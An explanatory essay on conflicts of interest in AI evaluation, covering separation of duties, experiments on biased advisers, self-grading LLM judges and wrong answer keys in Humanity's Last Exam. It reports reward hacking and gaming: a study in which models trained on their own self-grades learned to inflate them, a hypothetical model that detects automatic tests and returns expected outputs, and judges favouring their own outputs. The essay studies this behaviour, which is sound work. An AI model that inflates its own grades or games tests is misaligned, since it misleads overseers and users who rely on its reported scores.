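# Conflicts of interest when the people who write AI tests also grade them

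## The jobs in an AI evaluation and what it means to separate them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The most familiar form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses, which makes different systems' scores comparable. In other evaluations, specialists spend days or weeks trying to make a system fail. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI systems or of the organizations that operate them. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party to assure others that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

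Many people act on AI evaluation results without being able to check them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how buyers use scores as proxies for abilities they cannot assess directly, and how investors move money toward high scorers. Regulators also rely on public signals because they cannot observe a system's capabilities directly. Producing a score takes at least eight jobs. One party often does several of them, and sometimes that party also gains from a high or low score.

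### From a question to a published score

Suppose a chemist writes the question "How many stereoisomers does pentane-2,3,4-triol have?" (Stereoisomers have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space.) The question is called an item, and *writing* it is the first job. The writer chooses the subject and difficulty, which influences which systems will do well. In the second job, *keying*, someone supplies the answer key that a grader will use to mark responses. Here the key is the number four, but for a programming task it may be a set of automatic tests, and for an essay a rubric. In the third job, *checking*, a second chemist works the problem without seeing the key and compares results. This can catch mistakes. A hurried writer could apply the textbook formula 2³ = 8 to the three carbon centers and overlook the molecule's symmetry, which reduces the number to four.

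Someone then *runs the test*, which involves choosing which version of the system to use, how many attempts to allow, and whether to permit tools such as web search. A person, a panel, a program or another AI model then *grades* the answers. A sponsor *pays* for all this and may want something in return, such as ownership of the test items or early access to them. Whoever *publishes* the results decides which scores appear, when, and next to whose.

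The last job is *hearing appeals*. A developer whose system answered "four" when the answer key had "eight" needs someone to appeal to, and often there is no one. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) contrasts AI evaluations with high-stakes exams for people, which have proctors, identity checks and an appeals process.

A party can do one of these jobs and still have little say over the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's framework (what counts as harm, which metrics and automatic scorers to use) from authority over its content (the tasks, data and languages) and over its infrastructure (the computing power, funding and model access it needs). For example, in a 2025 joint exercise of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test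 data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing and analysis, and no published record shows Kenya running a model.

Adan and colleagues also coded twelve African evaluation projects, using the projects' documents. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the framework counts control of infrastructure toward independence. In practice, though, even a team that wrote every item may be unable to repeat its own test if another party controls access to the model.

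With the most capable commercial systems, that other party is usually the developer. Developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

### Conflict of interest, separation of duties and validity

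A person has a conflict of interest when others rely on their judgment and they would gain from a particular outcome of it. The term describes the person's situation, not their conduct, so a grader with a conflict may still mark every response correctly. The gain may be money, publicity, authorship or continued access to a company's models.

Brundage and colleagues say AI developers have a structural conflict of interest because the same firm that competes on capability and speed also judges whether its system is too risky to release. They point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Dave and colleagues note that outside evaluators can also have conflicts when they take payment from the developers they test or sell services to them.

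One company can do many of the jobs in an evaluation. *IBIB* (2026) ranks eleven AI systems for business use, several of them sold by competitors of Iterate.ai, which employs all the paper's authors and paid for the study. The benchmark's maintainer vouches for the answer key, and the test items are private, so readers cannot disprove the results. The paper discloses all of this and leaves out results for Iterate.ai's own systems. The company therefore cannot gain by ranking its own products highly, but it can still benefit when a competitor scores poorly.

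The standard remedy is separation of duties, which means dividing the steps of a process among parties so that no one can both produce a result and approve it. The idea has roots in bookkeeping. American accountants defined "internal check and control" in 1936 as a company's own measures for safeguarding its assets and checking its books, and broadened the concept in 1949 (Hay 1993, *Internal control*). In computing, Roger Needham observed in 1973 that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the two traditions together in 1987. They contrasted military computer security, which aims above all to keep secrets, with commercial security, which aims to prevent fraud and error, and made separation of duty one of the main mechanisms of commercial security. Their paper prompted a workshop that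 October, which the US standards institute, NIST, recorded in its *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, publishes the current official version of the rule in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, revised in May 2025. Under these standards, managers assign different people to authorize a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the assets involved. The steps of an evaluation match these duties fairly well. Running the test is a kind of processing, and checking the answer key is a kind of review. The assets are the unpublished items and answers, which someone has to keep.

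GAO also states two limits of separation. It cannot stop people who act together, and some offices have too few staff to divide the work, so their managers need other controls. Both limits apply to AI testing. *Benchmarking is Broken* lists collusion between benchmark makers and model makers among the field's problems. Only a handful of people may be able to check a research-level mathematics item, and they may well know its writer.

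The analogy with accounting fails in one respect. A bookkeeper who steals has to falsify an entry, which an auditor can check by counting the cash, but someone involved in an evaluation can bias the result without falsifying anything, by choosing items that suit one system. An independent grader would then mark every response correctly and still produce a misleading comparison, so separating grading from the other jobs does not keep the choice of items from being biased.

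When AI models do some of the work, the separation of jobs has to include them. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (2026) treats role separation as one of the qualities by which to judge a benchmark dataset and applies it to both people and AI agents, partly by giving agents different levels of access to data. In a benchmark, this could mean using one model to draft the questions and answer keys and a different model to grade the responses.

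Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. One correct answer about pentane-2,3,4-triol weakly supports the conclusion that a system understands stereochemistry, and barely supports the conclusion that it could do a chemist's job, no matter who graded the answer. Dave and colleagues built a simulated AI market in which scores diverged from what users experienced even though nobody graded dishonestly. The benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the users' needs did, and developers learned to invest where scores rose fastest. The researchers set many of those weights by hand, so the simulation demonstrates a possible mechanism rather than measuring a real one. It still shows that an evaluation can separate the jobs well and have poor validity. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators to disclose when no validated method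 exists for the question they are asked.

### Errors, leaks and loopholes

Three other problems also produce wrong scores, and people often confuse them with conflicts of interest.

If nothing depends on the answer, the chemist who records "eight" instead of "four" as the correct answer has made an ordinary mistake, and a second chemist would probably catch it. If the chemist earns a prize only for items that AI systems fail, the mistake becomes profitable, because every system that correctly answers "four" is marked wrong. The mistake may still be innocent, but the chemist now has less reason to look for it. GAO lists error, misuse and fraud among the risks that separating duties reduces, and a second checker helps against all three. A wrong answer key therefore doesn't prove that a conflict of interest caused the error.

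Test questions can also leak into training data, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls data contamination. If a developer trains a model on examples from a benchmark that is later used to evaluate it, the score may reflect memorization. This can happen by accident, for example if the chemist's item is on a public web page that the developer collected along with millions of others. Developers can also put test items into the training data deliberately, or train on examples that closely resemble the test, a practice that *The Benchmark Trap* discusses in connection with the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. Contamination can affect a score even when the grader has nothing to gain, because a disinterested grader would still give full marks to a memorized answer. However, a developer with a conflict of interest has little reason to search its training data for leaked items.

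A loophole in the grading lets the system under test produce a false result. If a grading program accepts any response containing the digit 4, a model can pass by listing every number from 1 to 20. On a programming task, a model might write code that recognizes the automatic tests and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. In these examples, the person who wrote the grading program gained nothing from the flaw, and the remedy is a better program. A conflict of interest arises only if the person who decides whether to fix the flaw also benefits from the inflated score.

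### Six common arrangements

The table gives the typical division of jobs in six arrangements. Individual cases depart from it.

A prize benchmark, such as Humanity's Last Exam, rewards outside experts for contributing difficult questions. In a sponsored test set, such as FrontierMath, a developer pays another organization to create the items. A commercial ranking is a league table run by a company with products or services to sell. In a self-graded contest, a developer enters its system in a competition written for people and marks the responses itself. A bounty program is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid findings, such as security flaws. Its "item" is the claim that a finder submits. In a paid audit, the developer under review pays for the examination.

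| Arrangement | Writing | Keying | Checking | Running the test | Grading | Paying | Publishing | Hearing appeals | Who gains, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize benchmark | Outside experts | The same experts | Organizer's reviewers | Organizer | Program or AI model, using the experts' key | Organizer or its sponsor | Organizer | Organizer, if anyone | Writers: prizes and credit for accepted items |
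| Sponsored test set | Experts whom the benchmark's maker hires | The same experts | Maker's reviewers | Maker, developer or both | Usually a program | Developer | Maker; developer for its own scores | Maker, if anyone | Developer: a high score on items it paid for. Maker: the contract |
| Commercial ranking | Ranking company or its users | Company, or users' votes | Company | Company | Company or users | Company, from sales or investors | Company | Company, if anyone | Company: business from those it ranks, or an edge over competitors |
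| Self-graded contest | Contest organizers | Organizers, or the developer's graders | Contest organizers | Developer | Developer, or graders it picks | Developer | Developer | Usually no one | Developer: publicity for a high mark |
| Bounty program | Outside finders | Operator, through its rules | Operator | Finders | Operator | Operator | Operator, or finders with its consent | Usually the operator | Finders: payment for accepted claims. Operator: savings on rejected ones |
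| Paid audit | Auditor, within an agreed scope | Auditor, a published standard or the developer's own policy | Auditor | Auditor, with access from the developer | Auditor | Developer | Auditor or developer, depending on the contract | Auditor | Developer: a favorable finding. Auditor: repeat business |

People in different jobs benefit from different results. Developers want high scores for their own systems. A prize can reward a writer for test items that systems fail, and the operator of a bounty program saves money each time it rejects a claim. A safeguard against inflated scores may therefore do nothing to prevent the operator from wrongly rejecting a claim.

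### First, second and third parties

Policy documents usually sort evaluations by the evaluator's relation to the developer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by its contractors, and third-party evaluation by outsiders. They say that outsiders are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds, and are independent, meaning that they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

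The case for outside evaluators starts from the weakness of first-party testing, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves," as Rumman Chowdhury said at an October 2024 workshop. Chowdhury heads Humane Intelligence, which conducts outside evaluations, so she also has a stake in the argument. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said at the same workshop that the company's third-party evaluations included work it solicits from a network of outside testers, work by specialist bodies such as government AI safety institutes, and independent research, some of which OpenAI funds. Under the California definitions, testers under contract to OpenAI would be second parties.

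Writers can use the term "third party" loosely even within one work. Brundage and colleagues at one point equate third-party statements with statements free of conflicts of interest. Elsewhere they call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Those safeguards would be unnecessary if being a third party guaranteed independence.

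The label "third-party" means only that the evaluator is a separate organization from the developer, which leaves out most of the jobs in the table. The developer may still have paid for the items, run the test on its own computers or held a veto over publication. Using an outside benchmark also doesn't prevent a developer from grading its own responses. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want evaluators to make public whether the developer pays them, what they are allowed to disclose, and how much time and access they had. They cite the testing of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath as an incident that showed the need for such norms. Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, fit the three categories even less well.

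Adan and colleagues define "independent" more strictly. They require that evaluators be able to use their own judgment and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

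## Does grading one's own work bias the grade?

Outside graders cost money and may understand a task less well than the person who wrote it. An organization that lets authors grade responses to their own items saves that money, and needs to know how much accuracy it gives up in return. The argument that it gives up a lot has four premises:

1. Grading leaves room for judgment.
2. The grader gains from one outcome.
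3. Nobody neutral rechecks the grade.
4. Readers cannot discount the bias.

Bias would arise because grading takes judgment and the graders stand to gain from the result. It would get into print because nobody rechecks the grades, and it would do harm because readers have difficulty detecting it. An objection to one of these points can therefore succeed without refuting the others. For example, if a neutral party rechecks every grade, the original graders may still be biased, but readers get a corrected result.

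### Objections to the premises

Some tasks leave a grader almost nothing to decide. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program gives the same verdict whoever runs it. However, someone first has to translate the original question into the formal language, and people still have to judge that translation, because an added assumption can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Most AI evaluations require more judgment than this. A grader with an essay rubric has to decide whether a vague sentence makes the required point, and even on a chemistry question with a numerical answer, a grader may have to decide how to score a response that gives two numbers.

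A grader who gains by inflating a score could lose more when others find out, so an evaluator that hopes to stay in business has a reason to be accurate. This works if customers can tell that a grade was wrong and remember who gave it. But a company that buys an AI system because of its benchmark score, and is then disappointed, can't easily tell whether the grader was too generous or the benchmark measured the wrong skill. Concern for reputation also deters only the bias that graders are aware of.

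Outsiders can also find errors when an author publishes the items, answer key, responses and grades, because anyone with the skill can then regrade the responses. But many evaluators keep items private so that they don't leak into training data. Even PeerBench, a proposed testing scheme that would eventually release its items, would keep them sealed at first. Running a new test instead usually requires the developer's cooperation. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations of the leading AI companies typically happen when the company opts in or pays.

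Finally, readers can learn from a disclosure which way a ranking may be biased, but to adjust for the bias they also need to know its size. A reader who learns that a ranking's publisher sells a competing product still can't tell whether to take two points or twenty off a score of 80.

### Taking a side changes private judgments

Representing a client appears to bias people's private judgment, even when they are rewarded for accuracy. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. Clients never saw these estimates, and agents earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of a figure set by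 a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, some a share that depended on the sale price, and some a small base payment with the hope of future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It does show that people can lean toward their side without being paid to. A further experiment, again with 112 people,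 paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million, and the gap was not significantly wider when agents knew their clients better.

Self-interest may not be the whole explanation. Agents read their client's valuation before giving their own, and people's estimates drift toward numbers they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The gap between the two sides remained after Moore and colleagues adjusted for the clients' figures, but the agents had also spent time thinking about one side's case, so they may have recalled its arguments more easily. This matters when designing safeguards, because a penalty can deter a grader who shades results on purpose but does little to help one who sincerely believes the biased grade.

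Professional auditors leaned toward their employers too. In the same paper, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five hypothetical cases that accounting rules left open. Half imagined working for the company whose accounts they were reviewing, and half for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for the second. The groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The auditors had reasons to be on guard. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. An eight-point difference on hypothetical cases is weak evidence of how large the effect is at work. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence because it changed who chose and paid real pollution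 auditors.

### When advisers disclose a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. They assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate, earning more the closer they came. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high estimates. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, according to Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

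| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

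Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but not enough to offset the increase. Their estimates became more scattered, and the typical error grew by about $1.50. Their average estimate still came within two cents of the true average, but partly by luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed their estimates back up. Estimators also earned less, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

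Cain and colleagues addressed some of these weaknesses in an experiment with 261 people, who estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each adviser now worked with the same estimator for four rounds. Suggestions averaged about $204,000 when advisers earned more for accuracy, $236,000 with an undisclosed conflict, and $255,000 with a disclosed one. A later direct replication also found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no effect on recipients' accuracy. In its pooled analysis of the two studies, however, recipients ended up financially worse off.

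After disclosing a conflict of interest, advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice. They may also feel free to be selfish because the other person has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in follow-up experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, found a stronger licensing effect when other people were watching. Public disclosure could therefore encourage licensing, although the meta-analysis did not test conflicts of interest in particular.

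Other experiments have not found that disclosure backfires. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found deceptive advice and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure. Their advisers did not expect recipients to react strongly to disclosure, and did not consider deception more acceptable after a warning, so both proposed causes of a backfire were largely absent.

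In other studies, disclosure reduced bias when recipients got feedback, when they could punish bad advice, or when advisers had a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and reply that they made lying unrealistically easy to identify. For instance, some advisers knew the narrow range in which the true value lay and recommended a number outside it. Cain is defending earlier work here, but the distinction between obvious and subtle bias is useful for AI evaluation. A reader who knows about the conflict can catch a grader who marks a plainly wrong number as correct, but a generous reading of an ambiguous essay is harder to catch. Disclosure may therefore help most with items that are already easy to check.

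Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* also used coin jars, this time to test the effect of reputation. Over 29 rounds, 72 people played advisers and clients. Advisers valued two jars from photographs, earning $0.75 for each client who chose them and another $0.50 if that client picked Jar A. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars, and later clients saw the average rating before choosing. Advisers systematically overvalued Jar A only when clients knew about the $0.50, and those clients did not fully allow for the bias.

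This supports the objection from reputation, but under conditions that favored it. Within the same round, clients learned the exact value of the jar they had picked and the approximate value of the other. Being chosen also paid more than steering a client's choice. People who rely on an AI benchmark rarely learn so quickly whether its grades were right.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also hurt advisers whose advice is good. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people on advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict, and they describe a "disclosure penalty." An honest benchmark author who has to disclose an awkward sponsor could face the same penalty.

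None of these experiments involved people grading AI systems. They support the idea that having a side can bias sincere judgment, and they suggest that readers may not correct for a conflict even when they know about it. They don't measure how much a benchmark author's conflict raises a score. Publishing the responses and grades is more useful than disclosing the conflict alone, because a skeptical reader can then regrade a sample instead of guessing how much to discount the score.

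### AI models that grade themselves

Evaluators increasingly use a large language model, called an LLM judge, to grade responses. The judge may be the same model that wrote the response, the test item or both. This can distort the grade even if the model has no stake in the outcome, so studies need to separate the effect of rewarding high grades from other causes of bias.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested what happens when a model's own grade is its reward. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of success instead of succeeding at the task. Africa works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarize news articles in a sentence. Over 500 rounds, training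 strengthened whatever behavior earned more reward. In the first condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the second, the model also graded itself from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect training. In the third, the self-grade was the reward.

The result is predictable from a short calculation. Suppose the expected true score for an answer is at most *r*, where *r* < 1. An honest model then earns at most *r* per round on average, while a model that always gives itself a 1 earns 1 whatever its answer. The inflating model leads by at least 1 − *r* on average after the first round, and because it can keep giving itself a 1, the honest model can never be expected to catch up. The experiment tested whether a model would learn this strategy in training.

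Self-grades on the summaries were more inflated when they determined the reward. They exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 when they had no effect on training. Llama's summaries also got worse, with accuracy of about 0.05 compared with 0.20 under external scoring. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to overgrade its work at the same time. Even on film reviews, where the right answer is clear, self-grades were about 0.20 too high when they determined the reward, but close to accuracy or below it when they had no effect on training.

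The 0.55 figure probably overstates the models' ordinary overconfidence. Africa and Ting measured the accuracy of summaries with ROUGE, which scores word overlap with a reference text. A good summary that uses different words scores well below 1, so a model that reasonably rated it at 0.75 would count as inflating its grade. The comparison between 0.92 and 0.55 is more reliable, because both conditions used the same prompt and the same measure.

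This is the AI study that comes closest to a human conflict of interest. But the "gain" was training that reinforced high grades, and the result doesn't show that the models wanted those grades or knew they were too high. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate grades to influence decisions about their own deployment, even without a direct reward. They did not test this and caution that larger models may behave differently.

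#### Models that write the test

In other studies the model receives no reward. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 passages in each of four less widely used languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated all the passages into English. Each model then graded the translations of its own passages, and each ranked itself first.

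To measure the bias, Xu and colleagues took the rank each model gave itself and subtracted the average rank the other two models gave it, so a negative result means the model rated itself more favorably than the others did. Gemini's average rank was 1.22 on its own test and about 1.48 on the others, a difference of −0.26. The researchers then separated writing from grading by having an unrelated scoring program grade the translations.

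| Model | Wrote the test; independent program graded | Wrote the test and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

Replacing the grader reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the passages already favored the model that wrote them. Each model's passages resembled one another even when the topics differed. Some were very repetitive, including the 22% of Gemini's passages that repeated four-word sequences ten or more times. Models translated their own repetitive text better than competing models did, an advantage that can be explained without a motive.

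The other models' rankings are an imperfect measure of true quality, since those models may also be biased. Xu and colleagues also chose languages in which the models differ noticeably. In widely used languages, all three scored almost perfectly, which leaves little bias to measure. Gemini showed no bias toward itself on Kurdish, and the researchers suggest this is because it writes more varied Kurdish.

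#### Preference or quality?

An AI judge that prefers its own answers may not be biased, because those answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model could correctly prefer its own answer to a much weaker model's every time, and a naive test would count this as bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes the same criticism of studies that compare a judge's scores without an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings.

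*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with verifiable answers to separate legitimate preference, where the judging model's own answer is better, from harmful preference, where it is not. Harmful preference persisted particularly on items that the judge had itself got wrong. This is a serious weakness in a grader, because a second opinion is most useful on those items. Larger judges, and judges that reasoned before answering, showed less harmful preference.

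Familiarity may explain some of the remaining preference. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of written feedback, models scored their own feedback higher than human experts did and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower. The paper attributes this to a preference for text that resembles what the judge would write, and notes that the bias can persist when a different model is the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites findings that judges favor models from their own family and models that function similarly. A different model is therefore a less independent grader than it appears, especially if the same company built both models.

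#### The same model as author and verifier

*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts mathematics exam items for Vietnamese twelfth-graders. One model writes an item and then, with different instructions, checks it in the role of a strict teacher. If the item fails, the model revises it, up to three times. An item needs three approvals in a row. The researchers ran the system with two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on the same 50 requirements, and each model approved its own items for 47 of them (94%).

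Mathematics educators then reviewed items without knowing which model had produced them. They passed 56.8% of 44 items from one model and 56.4% of 39 from the other. The 94% figure is the share of requirements that yielded an accepted item, while the 56% figure is the share of reviewed items that were ready for classroom use, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the model overrated its own work. Besides being correct, an item needed at least four out of five for both difficulty level and clarity to pass. On correctness alone, the educators passed 95.5% and 93.6%.

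Some errors did fall within the verifier's job. Its instructions included looking for ill-posed problems, yet the educators marked 14 problem statements as invalid and only two answers as wrong. Three approvals from the same model are not independent, because the model may overlook the same flaw each time. But Nguyen and colleagues did not try a different model as verifier, so the results can't show how many of these misses came from self-checking and how many from the limits of small models. The verifier also gained nothing by accepting an item.

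Blind experts also make mistakes. In one multiple-choice item about the equation of a plane, the listed answer was 5*x* − 2*y* − 3*z* = 0. Another option, −5*x* + 2*y* + 3*z* = 0, is the same equation multiplied by −1, so the item had two correct answers. Two reviewers still rated it mathematically correct, and it failed only because it scored low for clarity. Using an independent grader removes one source of error, but the grader still has to be careful and competent.

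### Three hard cases

Suppose an unpaid academic writes fifty essay questions on legal reasoning, publishes the rubric and grades several AI systems' responses. No money is at stake, but agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments leaned toward their clients' side even when paid a flat fee. The academic may have no client, but one who has argued in print that AI systems cannot reason about law still has a side. There is little reason to expect bias from an academic with no stake in the answer. A rubric narrows the grader's discretion without removing it. *Who Judges Matters* reports that Pombal and colleagues found LLM judges favoring models from their own family even when they graded by rubric. The double role is a modest risk here and is easy to address. If the academic also publishes the responses, a second person can grade a random sample, and the rate of disagreement gives readers a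 measure of the error.

Suppose a contestant submits a formal proof along with a proof checker it wrote, which accepts the proof. The contestant has a lot to gain and built the checker that judges its proof, much as Africa and Ting's models set their own reward in one condition. A flawed checker could accept a false proof, whether or not the flaw was deliberate. But if the proof is public, the argument for bias fails, because anyone can run the proof through an established checker the contestant didn't help write. A competent mathematician then has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. After both steps, neither the contestant's verdict nor its interest matters. If the contestant keeps the proof private, its verdict gives outsiders almost no evidence.

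The hardest case is a task that only its author understands, such as a specialist's item about an unpublished technique. Grading it requires judgment, no one else can recheck the grade, and readers can't estimate the bias. This is GAO's problem of an office with too few staff to divide the work. Adding a second grader would not solve it, because an unqualified grader would defer to the author. The author can still write down the answer and the reasoning before seeing any responses, which makes it harder to change the standard later. Someone else can remove the systems' names from the responses so that the author cannot knowingly favor one. Outsiders may also be able to check parts of the answer, such as a calculation or a citation.

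These measures would not reveal a mistake in the author's understanding of the technique. They would also do little about an author who wants every system to fail, since the author would still know the responses came from AI even with the names hidden. Until a second specialist can work through the item, its grade is one expert's opinion, and a benchmark that includes the item should report results with and without it.

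## Question writers who supply the answer key and compete for prizes

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark with 2,500 public questions, many of which few people besides their writers could check. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, based on recent research into the medieval pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. The question writers also supplied the answers and could win up to $5,000 for a question that leading AI models failed. It is therefore important to check for correct responses that the answer key counts as wrong.

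### Building the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, organized Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced the benchmark in a 2025 paper of the same name, and the journal *Nature* published a later account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000, and chose the winners themselves. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a coauthor of the paper.

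Before a writer could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it. The organizers rejected the question if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews, and about 6,000 questions remained after this stage. Organizers and expert reviewers chose the final questions and kept some private so they could detect models that had merely learned the public ones. After the release, they invited the public to report errors.

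Reviewers did not have to verify a writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The organizers had a practical reason for this rule, since there were 13,000 questions to review and a specialist might need hours to work through one research-level problem. But the rule meant that the writer could be the only person who had worked out the answer.

The organizers did separate grading from writing. OpenAI's o3-mini model compared each response with the answer key, allowing for differences in format such as a decimal in place of a fraction. The model had no stake in the result, but it could not correct the key, so any mistake the writer made in the key carried over into the grades.

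### Why the filter collects wrong keys

One HLE question asked where the damage was in a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The key gave the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. According to *HLE-Verified*, a recheck of the whole exam by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), the correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. Models that answered "midbrain" were marked wrong, which made the question look too hard for AI. A wrong key can therefore get an easy question through a filter that selects questions models fail.

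A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the share of submitted questions that have a wrong key. Let *a* be the probability that the models' answers fail to match a wrong key, and *b* the probability that the models miss a question whose key is right. Then the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

If 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong keys (*e* = 5%) and *a* is 95%, about 47 or 48 of the wrong keys get through. If the models miss 40% of the 950 sound questions, 380 of those also get through, and wrong keys make up 11% of the accepted questions. If the models miss only 10%, 95 sound questions get through, and the share of wrong keys rises to 33%.

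Better models therefore make the filter worse. As models improve, they answer more of the sound questions correctly, and those questions are removed. The models are still unlikely to match a wrong key, so nearly all the questions with wrong keys stay in. If writers give wrong keys for 5% of their questions and models miss only 2% of the sound ones, 71% of the surviving questions would have wrong keys. This would happen even if every writer were honest, careful and unpaid.

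HLE's own counts allow a rough estimate. The formula's denominator is the overall pass rate, about 13,000 out of 70,000, or 19%. If *a* is still 95%, each percentage point of wrong keys among the attempts becomes about five points among the questions that pass. An error rate of 5% would become about 26%. But the true error rate among the attempts is unknown, and the 70,000 attempts may include several versions of the same question.

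Repeatedly revising a question can also introduce errors. The organizers encouraged writers to modify a question when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, for example by changing the number of answer choices. A writer who revises until the models fail will stop at the first version that the models answer incorrectly, even if that version is flawed rather than harder.

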